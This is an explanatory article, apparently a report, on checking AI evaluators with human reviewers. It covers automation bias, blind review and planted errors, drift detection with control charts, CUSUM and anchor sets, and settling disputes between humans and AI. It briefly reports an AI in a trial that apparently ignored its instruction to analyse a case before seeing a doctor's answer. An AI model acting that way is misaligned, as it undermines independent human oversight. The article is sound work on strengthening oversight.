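Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions spent 66–79 seconds on each excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for those who didn't, partly because they had an extra question to answer. They failed hidden comprehension questions no more often, so a company checking for hurried or inattentive reviewers would have noticed nothing. The task is subjective, and some suggestions may have pointed people to themes they had overlooked, so the assisted labels aren't necessarily worse. But GPT-4's agreement with them is much weaker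 evidence of how good it is than agreement with unassisted labels would be.

Seeing an AI's answer also influences experts, though apparently less. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In their second estimates, they gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.44 and their own first estimate a weight of 0.55. The AI's weight was 0.48 with a ten-second limit and 0.41 without one. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

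Seeing the AI's figure made participants' estimates of the percentage of tumour cells more accurate on average. Without a time limit, the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But some genetic tests need at least 25% tumour cells. In 560 judgements of whether an image met that threshold, participants followed the AI from wrong to right 29 times and from right to wrong 38 times. Some of the 38 may be ordinary inconsistency, because nobody repeated the task without the AI for comparison. Showing reviewers the AI's figure can therefore improve their final estimates and still make those estimates unreliable as a check on the AI.

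Researchers have found much larger effects when they plant wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

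Training may not prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on language models, including how to judge their output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, while the others scored 84.9%.

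The other doctors were getting correct advice, so that gap combines the harm done by bad advice with the lack of good advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) avoids this problem by including decisions that clinicians made without AI. Among its 259 American clinicians, those who saw wrong predictions made significantly less accurate treatment decisions than clinicians did unaided.

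*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, professionals did tasks from their own work, and the studies of this kind that did find the bias had much weaker evidence for it. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no reason to check the AI properly. Pathologists therefore probably defer less in daily practice than Schroeder's figures indicate. The figures may be a better guide to temporary scorers and hired annotators, who have less training and less at stake.

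### When the check gets weaker

When a reviewer defers to an AI evaluator, the disagreement rate falls but the evaluator makes just as many errors. Suppose the evaluator is wrong on 5% of items, a reviewer working alone is wrong on 3%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 7.7% of items. If the reviewer then starts to accept some of the evaluator's verdicts without looking at the items, the disagreement rate drops below 7.7%, though the evaluator is still wrong on 5% of items.

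| Items accepted without looking | Disagreement rate | Evaluator's error rate | Errors in the reviewer's final verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 5% | 3.0% |
| Half | 3.9% | 5% | 4.0% |
| Nine in ten | 0.8% | 5% | 4.8% |

The final verdicts get worse, even though the 90% drop in the disagreement rate looks like a great success. When the reviewer copies a mistake, both verdicts contain it, so comparing them can't reveal it.

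A very low disagreement rate can be a warning. Even a perfect evaluator would disagree with this reviewer on 3% of items, because the reviewer gets that many wrong when working alone. If the rate is 0.8%, either the reviewer is copying the evaluator or the two make many of the same mistakes. The company can use this test only if it knows the reviewer's error rate when working alone.

### Blind review, delayed display and planted errors

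The most direct remedy is to hide the first verdict. In cytology this means removing the ink dots and having the second person screen the whole slide, which takes far longer than looking at the marked cells. The choice of cases must not reveal the verdict either. If reviewers receive only flagged items, they know the evaluator flagged each one, even if their display doesn't show it.

The Polish audit dealt with this by mixing the suspected misses with randomly chosen slides. Its final analysis covered 374 suspected misses and 866 other slides, and three experts read all of them. About 70% of the expert readings were of slides included only to keep the experts blind. A company can reduce this extra work by making only a random part of its review blind. If people disagree with the evaluator on 8% of the blind items and 3% of otherwise similar items where they see its verdict, the difference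 is an estimate of how much they defer to it.

Hiding a verdict can have side effects if people know that an AI has examined the case. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, clinicians made more accurate decisions when wrong predictions were withheld than when they were shown. But clinicians who knew only that the AI had abstained were more likely to leave patients who needed treatment untreated. Reviewers may similarly take a missing flag to mean that an item is probably fine.

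With delayed display, reviewers record their own verdict before they see the AI's, and can then change it. The first verdict can serve as the check, and the second can still benefit from the AI. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared this order with showing the AI's opinion first, in a trial with 70 American doctors. Doctors who answered first took 688 seconds a case, against 631 for those who saw the AI's opinion first, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers left out doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and was statistically significant.

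Overall scores were similar, at 82% for doctors who answered first and 85% for those who saw the AI first, compared with 75% for doctors without AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who answered first. Delaying the AI's display may therefore reduce accuracy somewhat, as well as take more time.

The trial also had an unexpected problem with independence. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI system along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't. An AI evaluator should therefore give its verdict before it receives the reviewer's, because an instruction to ignore the reviewer's opinion may not be enough.

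Planting known errors among the cases tests the reviewers. The Welsh review mentions at least two laboratories that put known positive slides among those awaiting rapid review, to see whether staff would find them. A company could do the same by inserting defective items that the evaluator appears to have passed. Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted defects, or 60%. In the earlier example, they overturned 19 of 950 passes. If they caught only 60% of the errors there too, the sample contained about 32, and the estimate for all 9,500 passes rises from 190 missed defects to about 317.

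The result depends heavily on which errors the company plants. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from corporate tables on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. A company that planted only swapped digits would greatly overestimate how well its reviewers catch other errors.

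Realistic planted errors take time to prepare and check, and the company or laboratory has to remove them before anyone acts on the verdicts. They are probably the best way to find out whether reviewers are still paying attention, but they cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought of. A blind sample of real items can reveal other kinds, so it is better for estimating the evaluator's error rate.

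### Rewards for agreeing

Blind review does little good if readers still have a reason to agree. A cytotechnologist's daily slide limit depends partly on agreement with the pathologist. Under federal rules, laboratories should not treat the 100-slide maximum as a target, but a cytotechnologist who wants a higher limit or a good appraisal still benefits from a low disagreement rate.

Imagine a cytotechnologist who cares only about having as few recorded disagreements as possible. They are unsure about a slide, and p is the probability that the pathologist would call it abnormal. If they refer the slide as abnormal, the chance of a disagreement is 1 − p. If they call it negative, a disagreement arises only if the laboratory happens to rescreen it and the rescreener finds it abnormal. With a 10% rescreen and a rescreener who reads like the pathologist, that chance is 0.1p. Referring the slide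 is the safer choice for the cytotechnologist only if:

1 − p < 0.1p, or p > 0.91

If a slide is equally likely to be abnormal or negative, referring it carries a 50% risk of a recorded disagreement, while calling it negative carries only a 5% risk. To avoid disagreements, the cytotechnologist would refer only the slides they were almost certain were abnormal. Few people would go this far when a patient's health is at stake, but the incentive is to call uncertain slides negative and so miss lesions.

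Weighting corrects the estimate and also reduces this incentive. If each disagreement found in the rescreen counts ten times, the threshold falls from 91% to 50%. That is still too high for cancer screening, because missing a lesion is worse than referring a healthy woman's slide. A laboratory that uses the rate to judge its staff should give a missed lesion many times the weight of an unnecessary referral.

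Reviewers also have an incentive to agree, because agreeing is usually less work. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, half of the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer figures than the other half, both wrong and correct ones, so they missed more errors but were no less accurate overall. Two companies with the same evaluator and equally accurate reviewers could therefore report different disagreement rates because disagreeing takes longer on one company's form. Asking for a short reason for every verdict, including agreement, would make the effort more equal.

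Paying for accuracy may not help much. Beck and colleagues offered half of the workers a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate tenth, and it made no meaningful difference. The bonus was small and most people couldn't win it, so a larger one that more people could win might work. Workers' attitudes mattered more, with those who viewed AI favourably accepting more of its errors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that automation bias seems to vary with how accountable people are for the result. None of this shows what would happen if a company paid reviewers to agree with its evaluator, but doing so would be unwise because reviewers could earn the reward without looking at any items.

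Companies also reward the evaluator for agreement when they adjust it until it matches human labels. If the people who wrote those labels had seen the evaluator's verdicts, the company is partly training it to reproduce its own verdicts. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, switching to the assisted labels would have raised GPT-4's score considerably without any change to the model. The labels used to adjust or score an evaluator should come from people who have not seen its verdicts.

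## Telling a real change from chance, and finding who changed

Even if reviewers work blind on a random sample, the disagreement rate varies from week to week because each sample contains different items. Anyone using the rate to detect drift has to decide how large a change needs an explanation, and then work out whether the AI evaluator, the reviewers or the mix of items changed.

### Control charts

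Suppose that people review 300 of an AI evaluator's verdicts a week and have long disagreed with 5% of them. That is 15 disagreements in an average week, but 11 or 20 would be unremarkable. A control chart plots each week's rate against limits that chance alone will rarely cross. For a proportion, University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the limits as:

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the usual rate and n is the number of items reviewed. The square root is the standard deviation (sigma) of the weekly rate, so these are called three-sigma limits. In the example, sigma is 1.26 percentage points, which puts the upper limit at 8.8%, or 27 disagreements in a week. If nothing has changed, chance produces a week that high about once in seven and a half years. The lower limit is 1.2%, and a week below it also needs attention because reviewers who start copying the evaluator push the rate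 down.

A limit that gives so few false alarms is also slow to detect a real change. If the true rate rises to 8%, the average week has 24 disagreements, which is still below the limit. The table shows how long the chart takes to signal this rise with different amounts of reviewing.

| Items reviewed a week | Upper limit | Chance of a signal each week | Average delay | Items reviewed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
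| 50 | 14.2% | 4% | 23 weeks | About 1,100 |
| 300 | 8.8% | 29% | 3.4 weeks | About 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 87% | 1.2 weeks | About 1,200 |

The chart needs roughly 1,100 reviewed items in every row, so a company that reviews 50 items a week can't shorten the delay much by grouping them differently. If it combined six weeks into one point of 300 items, the average delay would still be about 21 weeks.

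Clary and colleagues warn that rates may swing widely by chance in a laboratory with 500 or fewer Pap tests a year. The disagreement rate is especially variable because it is based only on referred slides. Suppose such a laboratory refers 48 slides a year and the pathologist usually disagrees on 35% of them. The three-sigma limits for a whole year are 14% and 56%, so the yearly rate would usually stay within them even if the pathologist began to disagree on 50% of slides. In the College of American Pathologists' survey, 64.8% of laboratories checked their diagnostic rates monthly. In this example, a monthly check would cover about four referred slides.

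Some laboratories instead use a rolling total of the last 12 months, which is steadier but slower to respond. Three months after a permanent change, nine of the 12 months still predate it, so the total reflects only about a quarter of the change.

### Adding up small differences

A basic control chart judges each week separately. Ten weeks in a row at 7% would be strong evidence that a 5% rate had risen, but no single week would cross the 8.8% limit. Some charts therefore also signal when many points in a row fall on the same side of the centre line, which marks the usual rate. *Sense and sensibility*, a study of such rules, illustrates a moderate but lasting shift with a run of 13 points below that line.

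A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart makes fuller use of the small differences by keeping a running score. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, gives the formula for yes-or-no outcomes. In a chart set up to detect a rise in the disagreement rate from 5% to 8%, each disagreement adds ln(0.08 / 0.05) = 0.470 to the score and each agreement subtracts ln(0.95 / 0.92) = 0.032. The score can't go below zero. While the true rate is 5%, the score keeps falling back to zero, but it tends to climb once the rate is above about 6.4%. The chart signals when the score passes a limit. A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real rise.

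By a standard approximation, a CUSUM with as few false alarms as the control chart would take about nine weeks to detect the rise to 8% at 50 items a week, instead of 23. At 300 items a week, it would take about 2.3 weeks instead of 3.4. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a software manual, recommends the method for gradual drift, which may never produce a single week that stands out.

Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, used routine hospital records to compare deliveries in 2005 with the usual rate of newborns in poor condition from 2001–2004. They kept separate charts for women who had given birth before and women who had not, so that a change in the mix of mothers would not look like a change in care. A company could likewise keep a separate chart for each type of item its evaluator judges.

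### Checking after every item

Software can recalculate a disagreement rate each time a reviewer finishes an item, but running a statistical test each time makes a false alarm more likely. A single test at the usual 5% level has a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm. Across 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Tests that share most of their data are not independent, so the chance grows more slowly, but it keeps growing as long as testing continues. Three-sigma charts have a milder form of the same problem. A chart with weekly points of 300 items each has about a 12% chance of a false alarm in a year.

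An e-process is a measure of accumulated evidence that people can check as often as they like. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain it as the wealth of a player in a betting game. Imagine a gambler with £1 who bets that the disagreement rate is 8% rather than 5%. Each disagreement multiplies the gambler's money by 0.08 / 0.05 = 1.6, and each agreement multiplies it by 0.92 / 0.95 = 0.968. If the rate is really 5%, the average multiplier is:

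0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × 0.968 = 1

The gambler then can't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 5%, no matter how long the game lasts or how often anyone looks, so an alarm set at £20 has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm. If the rate is 8% from the start, the gambler reaches £20 after about 390 items on average.

The CUSUM's points are the logarithms of these same multipliers, but a CUSUM in effect tops the gambler up to £1 whenever the money falls below that. This helps it respond to a change that comes late, but it also makes an eventual false alarm certain. Without top-ups, a gambler who has bet through 1,000 items at the old 5% rate typically has about a tenth of a penny left, and then needs about 1,250 items at 8% to reach £20. Practical versions reduce this loss by betting less when earlier results give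 little reason to bet.

### A separate alarm for the evaluator

These methods can show that something has changed but not what. When Clary and colleagues asked laboratories about past shifts in their diagnostic rates, the most common explanations for a laboratory-wide shift were a new technique and feedback to staff about missed cases. The laboratories gave these explanations afterwards, and the rates alone could not confirm them.

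When a company uses an AI judge to monitor a product, such as a chatbot, a fall in the average score means either that the product has got worse or that the judge has become harsher, perhaps because its provider updated it without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to test one of these explanations as the data come in.

Before monitoring starts, the company sets aside an anchor set, a fixed collection of items and their human labels. Li uses 200 items. After every five live items, the current judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor item. Clinical chemistry laboratories have long done something similar. Henry and Ephraim (1985), in *‘Instant’ cusums from a discrete analyser*, explain that most batches of patient samples include control samples, whose results can reveal a trend in the equipment.

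For each re-scored item, with scores from 0 to 1, Li calculates a gap:

g = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

A gap of 0.5 means the judge and the label agree, and a lower gap means the judge is harsher. The baseline is the judge's average gap over the whole anchor set at the start, so a judge that has always been slightly harsh does not cause an alarm.

The system then bets that the gap has moved. When it bets that the judge has become harsher, each result multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ × (baseline − g), where λ, the size of the bet, depends only on earlier results. Suppose the baseline is 0.48 and the judge gives 0.50 to an item that people labelled 0.75. The gap g is then 0.375, and with λ = 1 the wealth grows by 10.5%. Starting from 1, the wealth would pass 100 after 47 such results in a row. Li's main data have five scoring criteria, each with one bet on a harsher judge and one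 on a more lenient judge. The anchor alarm sounds when any of these ten bets reaches 100, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 10%.

A second alarm uses similar bets to test whether the product's quality has dropped on any criterion in any topic. A cheap judge scores every live item, and the main judge scores about 30% of them. If the main judge becomes harsher, these scores fall too, so the product alarm can go off when quality hasn't dropped. A change in the product can't set off the anchor alarm, because the anchor items and their labels are fixed. An anchor alarm therefore means that the judge has changed, unless it is a false alarm.

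The product alarm may sound first even when the judge is to blame. Li therefore waits for a further number of items, the guard window, before blaming the product. The verdict is "none", "system" (the product) or "judge". With a guard window of 300 items, the rule works like this:

| Product alarm | Anchor alarm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | None |
| Item 600 | Never | System |
| Item 600 | Item 750 | Judge |
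| Item 600 | Item 1,000 | System |
| Item 1,098 | Item 735 | Judge |

In the fourth row the judge has probably changed, but the anchor alarm came too late, so the verdict is that the product changed. A longer window would prevent this mistake, but it would also delay the verdict whenever the product really has changed.

### How well it worked

Li tested the method on about 1,500 chatbot answers with human ratings. Each run had 1,200 items, with a change after item 300. In one set of 60 runs, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores slightly, by up to 0.07. The method gave the verdict "judge" in all 60 runs, typically about 500 items (100 anchor scores) after the change. Li's comparison with other methods lists a detection rate of 97%, so in two of the runs the alarm probably sounded before the change.

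The method needed a large anchor set. With 50 anchor items, re-scored after every 20 live items, it detected the new version of the judge in only four of 60 runs. The new version was also an easy test of attribution, because it was more lenient and so couldn't set off the product alarm, which responds only to falling scores.

Li ran a better test with a stricter prompt, which told the same judge to choose the lower score when in doubt. This lowered the averages on four of the five criteria by 0.04 to 0.15. With a guard window of 50 items, the verdict was "judge" in 91 of 120 runs. With 300 items, it was "judge" in 110 runs and wrongly "system" in the other ten. In half of the 120 runs, the product had got worse too. Li counts "judge" as correct in those runs because nobody can trust a changed judge's scores, but this means that 53 of the 110 "judge" verdicts missed a real fault in the product.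 A company that receives this verdict should re-score recent items with a corrected judge before assuming that the product is fine.

The method was weaker at finding faults in the product. When only the product got worse, the verdict was "system" in 41 of 60 runs and "none" in 17.

Li also ran two older methods on the same anchor scores. A rolling z-test compared recent scores with the baseline at the 5% level after every new score. Page–Hinkley, a relative of the CUSUM, used a limit calibrated on 60 streams without a change.

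| Method | False alarms without a change | New version detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's e-process | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| Rolling z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% |

The z-test gave a false alarm on three-quarters of the streams in which nothing changed. In the runs with a change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change. A team using this test would soon learn to ignore its alarms. Page–Hinkley's poor result may be partly due to its settings, so it isn't a reason to reject cumulative-sum tests in general.

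Li repeated the tests on a set of summaries without adjusting the method. The stricter prompt lowered scores more than it had in the earlier tests, and all 120 verdicts were correct. The new version was harder to detect, with 50 of 60 verdicts correct.

### When the date of the change is known

A company that chooses when to update its evaluator can test the update without continuous monitoring, by scoring the same items with both versions and comparing the results once. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this for five version changes, using 977 Brazilian practice essays marked out of 1,000. The average score fell by 19, 71 and 133 points in three of the changes and rose by 45 and 125 in the other two.

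Comparing each essay's two scores removes the effect of differences between essays, so a few essays are enough to find a large change. With 20 essays, this comparison detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays.

Sunkavalli also tested whether monitoring agreement with human scores would work, which is close to monitoring a disagreement rate. Agreement also moved clearly in four of the five version changes. But with 20 essays, this measure detected the 133-point shift only 77% of the time, and it couldn't show whether the new version was harsher or more lenient. A disagreement rate can therefore signal that something has changed, but a company that also has the scores should compare them directly.

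Partway through the study, a provider withdrew one of the judges. A company should therefore store the old version's scores on its anchor items, since it may not be able to produce them later.

An average can also hide the most damaging changes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three models score research proposals. The new version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, though it still wrote a different, specific justification for each one. Its average score showed only that it had become more lenient. But switching to the new version would have replaced 59% of the proposals selected as the best 30%.

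The new version of Gemma was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on 48 anchor proposals, but by only 0.11 on 220 others, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those 220, it was 0.80 stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones, and these changes partly cancelled out in the average. Li's gap is also an average, so opposite changes could cancel out there too and cause no alarm.

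Zhang and Yang propose checking about 200 scores on anchor items before a new version goes into use. If the scores have bunched together, the company should not use the new version. If the order of the items has changed, it should re-score old items or keep the old version. If all scores have only moved up or down, it can adjust for that.

### What frozen anchors cannot show

An evaluator can fail without changing. Suppose a shop's chatbot starts answering questions about insurance, and the evaluator, which has never judged such answers, passes many wrong ones. Li's rule would give the verdict "none", because the evaluator's scores on the old anchor items stay the same and the live scores haven't fallen. If the evaluator wrongly failed good answers instead, the live scores would fall and the verdict would be "system".

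Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, call this kind of failure "judge drift", in which a fixed judge comes to agree less with people because the incoming cases have changed. They simulated it with online shopping conversations and found that repeatedly revising the judge's prompt could restore its performance. The revisions required human scores for the new conversations, which an old anchor set does not include.

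A frozen set can also miss a change that affects only one kind of item. If ten of 200 anchor items involve computer code and the evaluator starts scoring only those items 0.2 lower, its average score on the anchor set falls by 0.01. The labels can also become outdated. If a company decides that good answers must now be short, an evaluator that correctly follows the new rule will disagree with the old labels more often and set off the anchor alarm.

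Regularly adding recent items with fresh human labels remedies all three problems. Netflix, for instance, draws a weekly sample that favours newer titles, as *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes. The company should score both the old and new anchor sets for a while, because a change of anchor items can otherwise look like a change in the evaluator.

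### When the reviewers change

Human reviewers drift too, and a company can test for this by mixing old items into their work without showing the earlier verdicts. NCES, the US agency for education statistics, does this for the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a test of school pupils. The agency gives current scorers a pool of answers from an earlier assessment and compares the new scores with the old ones.

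NCES allows for ordinary inconsistency because people never repeat their verdicts perfectly. On questions with two or three possible scores, it expects agreement between current and earlier scores to be within eight percentage points of the agreement between scorers in the earlier year. For more complex questions, it allows ten points. If two scorers in the earlier year agreed on 85% of the answers to a simple question, current scorers should match the old scores on at least 77%.

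The direction of the changes also helps show whether reviewers' standards have moved. Suppose reviewers re-rate 200 old items and change 14 verdicts, 12 from pass to fail and two from fail to pass. If their standards had not moved, changes in either direction would be equally likely. A split at least this uneven would then happen about 1.3% of the time, so the reviewers have probably become stricter.

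That calculation works only if the company chose the old items without regard to their first verdicts. If it chose many old fails, more verdicts could change from fail to pass simply because there were more fails to change. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) finds that the usual statistics for re-scored answers can be seriously misleading for this kind of reason. Reweighting the results corrects their average but not necessarily the margin of error. The same problem can arise when people check a sample of an AI system's scores.

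Trained scorers may drift very little. Measurement Inc., a company that scores school tests, reports that its scorers became slightly stricter on some kinds of answer and more lenient on others. The total effect was less than one point on scales with ranges of 432 to 582 points. This is the company's account of its own staff, and reviewers with less training and supervision may well drift more.

A company that uses both checks can narrow down the cause of a change. The table below is based on reasoning from the definitions of the measures, not on an experiment.

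| What changed | Disagreement on live items | AI's scores on anchor items | Reviewers' blind re-ratings of old items | Share of live items the AI flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI became stricter or more lenient | Usually moves, up or down | Move | Steady | Moves |
| The reviewers' standards shifted | Usually moves, up or down | Steady | Move | Steady |
| The reviewers began to copy the AI | Falls | Steady | Steady | Steady |
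| Familiar defects became more common | Usually moves | Steady | Steady | Rises |
| A new kind of item arrived | May move | Steady | Steady | May move |
| The AI and the reviewers both adopted a new rule | May stay steady | Move | Move | Usually moves |

The disagreement rate can change in every row, so the company can't identify the cause from the rate alone. In the last row, the rate may stay steady while everything else changes. When both checks on old items are steady, the cause is probably in the live items or in how people review them. The company can compare blind reviews with ordinary ones to look for copying, and calculate the rate separately for each type of item to look for a change in the mix of items.

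### Cytology's fixed reference

The disagreement rate in a cytology laboratory also moves if either the cytotechnologist or the pathologist changes, so it doesn't show which of them changed. The yearly proficiency test checks each of them against slides that others have diagnosed. In 2025, the pass rate was 97% for cytotechnologists and for pathologists who work with a cytotechnologist, but 84% for other pathologists.

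The last figure, the worst in 11 years, may be due to chance. This group's pass rate had been between 87% and 94% in the previous ten years, according to CMS, and its failure rate had averaged 9.6%. For a group of only 183, that average gives an upper three-sigma limit of 16.1%. The actual failure rate was 15.8%, which is inside the limit but close enough to it to justify a careful look at the next result.

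The test reveals very little about drift in a single reader. A reader who is right on 95% of such slides has a 60% chance of getting all ten right, and one who is right on 90% still has a 35% chance. A reader's error rate could therefore double without affecting that year's result. People also know when they are taking the test and can read more carefully than usual. An AI evaluator can score 200 anchor items every week, mixed in with its ordinary work, so a company can test it far more thoroughly than a laboratory can test its staff.

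The proficiency test has one advantage over most anchor sets in that its answers come from outside the laboratory. It can therefore expose mistakes that a cytotechnologist and a pathologist share, which their disagreement rate can't. An anchor set labelled by a company's own reviewers contains their mistakes, so an evaluator that makes the same mistakes will score well on it. To catch such shared mistakes, the company would need labels from experts who had no part in training or checking the evaluator.

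## Settling disagreements when the AI may be the better judge

A company has less reason than a laboratory to presume that its reviewers are right, and even less as its AI evaluator improves. Suppose reviewers are wrong on 8% of items and the evaluator's errors are independent of theirs. If the evaluator is also wrong on 8%, the reviewer is wrong in half of their disagreements. If the evaluator's error rate falls to 2%, they disagree on 9.7% of items, and the reviewer is wrong in 81% of those disagreements. A company that counted every disagreement as the evaluator's mistake would then overestimate the evaluator's error rate almost fivefold.

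### Who was right in recent disputes

In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) studied a virtual urgent-care clinic in the United States. Patients answered about 25 questions in a chat, and an AI made by K Health suggested a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then saw the patient by video and made the decisions. The AI and the physician matched on every point in 262 of 461 visits and differed on at least one in the other 199.

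Four experienced physicians scored both sets of recommendations for all 199 disputed visits and a random 85 of the others. After weighting, they rated the AI higher in 20.8% of visits, the physician higher in 11.3%, and the two equally in 67.9%. Since the AI and the physician fully agreed in only 56.8% of visits, they must have tied in at least a quarter of the disputed ones.

The AI did better mainly where physicians had skipped a test or departed from guidelines, such as by prescribing antibiotics for a viral infection. Physicians did better at avoiding needless trips to the emergency department. They also responded better when a patient's story changed between the chat and the video call, because they had newer information than the AI.

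Several features of the study favoured the AI. The adjudicators knew which recommendations were the AI's, K Health paid for the study, and its employees took part in the adjudication. The top score required following guidelines, which K Health had built into the AI as rules. The study also left out 133 visits in which the AI had low confidence and withheld its recommendations. Nobody followed up the patients. The study is good evidence that a physician's decision can't be assumed correct, but weaker evidence that the AI was better.

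Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, used a blind adjudicator to settle disputes over AI grading. The decision model Jev and the language model GPT-6 Astra judged other models' answers on three benchmarks, which are test sets with fixed labels. A member of the research team, who saw neither the labels nor the AI verdicts, examined every item in a set of 990 on which at least one judge contradicted the label. An AI system then repeated the task, and one of the researchers decided the 39 items on which it differed from the first adjudicator. On 55 items, both judges had contradicted the label:

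| Benchmark and task | Items | Label right | AI judges right | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval: does the evidence support the answer? | 26 | 1 | 24 | 1 |
| RewardBench: which answer is better? | 14 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| JudgeBench: which answer to a hard question is correct? | 15 | 4 | 1 | 10 |

On HaluEval, correcting the labels raised GPT-6's accuracy from 86.7% to 98.3% and Jev's from 87.5% to 95.8%, putting GPT-6 ahead. But the AI judges were clearly right in only one of the 15 JudgeBench disputes, so a company can't assume that a result from one task will hold for another. The AI judges were also disagreeing with benchmark labels, which may be less reliable than a professional's verdict.

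In a study of grammar, a benchmark's designers were usually right when language models disagreed with them, if ordinary speakers decide what is acceptable. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, used pairs of sentences in which the designers had meant one sentence to be acceptable and the other not. Three language models chose the better sentence in each pair, and the researchers compared their choices with those of native speakers or crowd workers. When a model rejected the designers' choice, the human votes supported the model in only 21–36% of cases in English and 28–33% in Quebec French. When a single speaker rejected the designers' choice, the other speakers supported that speaker even less often, in 16% of cases in English and 22% in French.

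In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a language model judged whether reported software flaws matched known ones. Two doctoral students in security checked 50 of the reports without seeing the model's verdicts. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the model on 48. The model had rejected the other two, which both students accepted, and the researchers counted these as the model's mistakes. That is reasonable when two specialists independently reach the same answer, though nobody settled the two disputes separately.

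### Where a reference can come from

Anyone who wants to settle such disputes needs a reference standard, and each source of one has its own cost, delay and bias.

| Reference | Cost | Delay | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third reader | One expert reading per dispute | Hours or days | May share the first person's training and mistakes |
| Majority panel | Three or more readings per item | Days or weeks | Outvotes a minority that is right |
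| Later outcome | Low if records exist, otherwise high | Weeks to years | Missing for many cases, often because of the verdict itself |
| Checkable answer | Low once someone has written the check | Almost none | Covers only some tasks, and the key may be wrong |

Random mistakes by a third reader move the split of decisions towards 50–50. If the evaluator is right in 70% of disputes and the third reader picks the right side 80% of the time, the third reader sides with the evaluator in only 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of them. A third reader who shares the first person's habits favours that person. Hiding who gave which verdict helps, but the format of a verdict can reveal its source, which is why Zeltzer and colleagues could not blind their adjudicators.

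Expert review takes a lot of time. The urgent-care study needed 684 physician reviews of 284 visits, which would take 228 hours at about 20 minutes each. Disputed cases are often hard for the adjudicators as well. The first two adjudicators differed enough to need a third in 114 of the 199 disputed visits, but in only two of the 85 others.

A panel's majority vote reduces random mistakes, but it can't correct a mistake that most members make. If three readers are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 97% of the time. Each added reader helps less as the panel grows. In Tang and Qu's English data, one speaker matched the majority of the remaining speakers on 86.9% of pairs, a panel of three on 91.9%, and a panel of five on 93.4%.

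Outcomes don't depend on a reader's opinion, but people's decisions affect which outcomes anyone sees. Only a fifth of the disputed Pap tests that Stelow and colleagues studied had a tissue result. Similarly, if a reviewer blocks a product listing that an evaluator passed, nobody learns whether it would have drawn complaints. A sensible decision can also turn out badly by chance, so outcomes are better for comparing readers over many cases than for settling a single case.

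Checkable answers are the best way to settle a disagreement where they exist, as when a program either runs correctly or fails. But a fixed answer key isn't always right. Li and colleagues replaced 28 of 240 HaluEval labels after their adjudication.

### Settling only the disagreements

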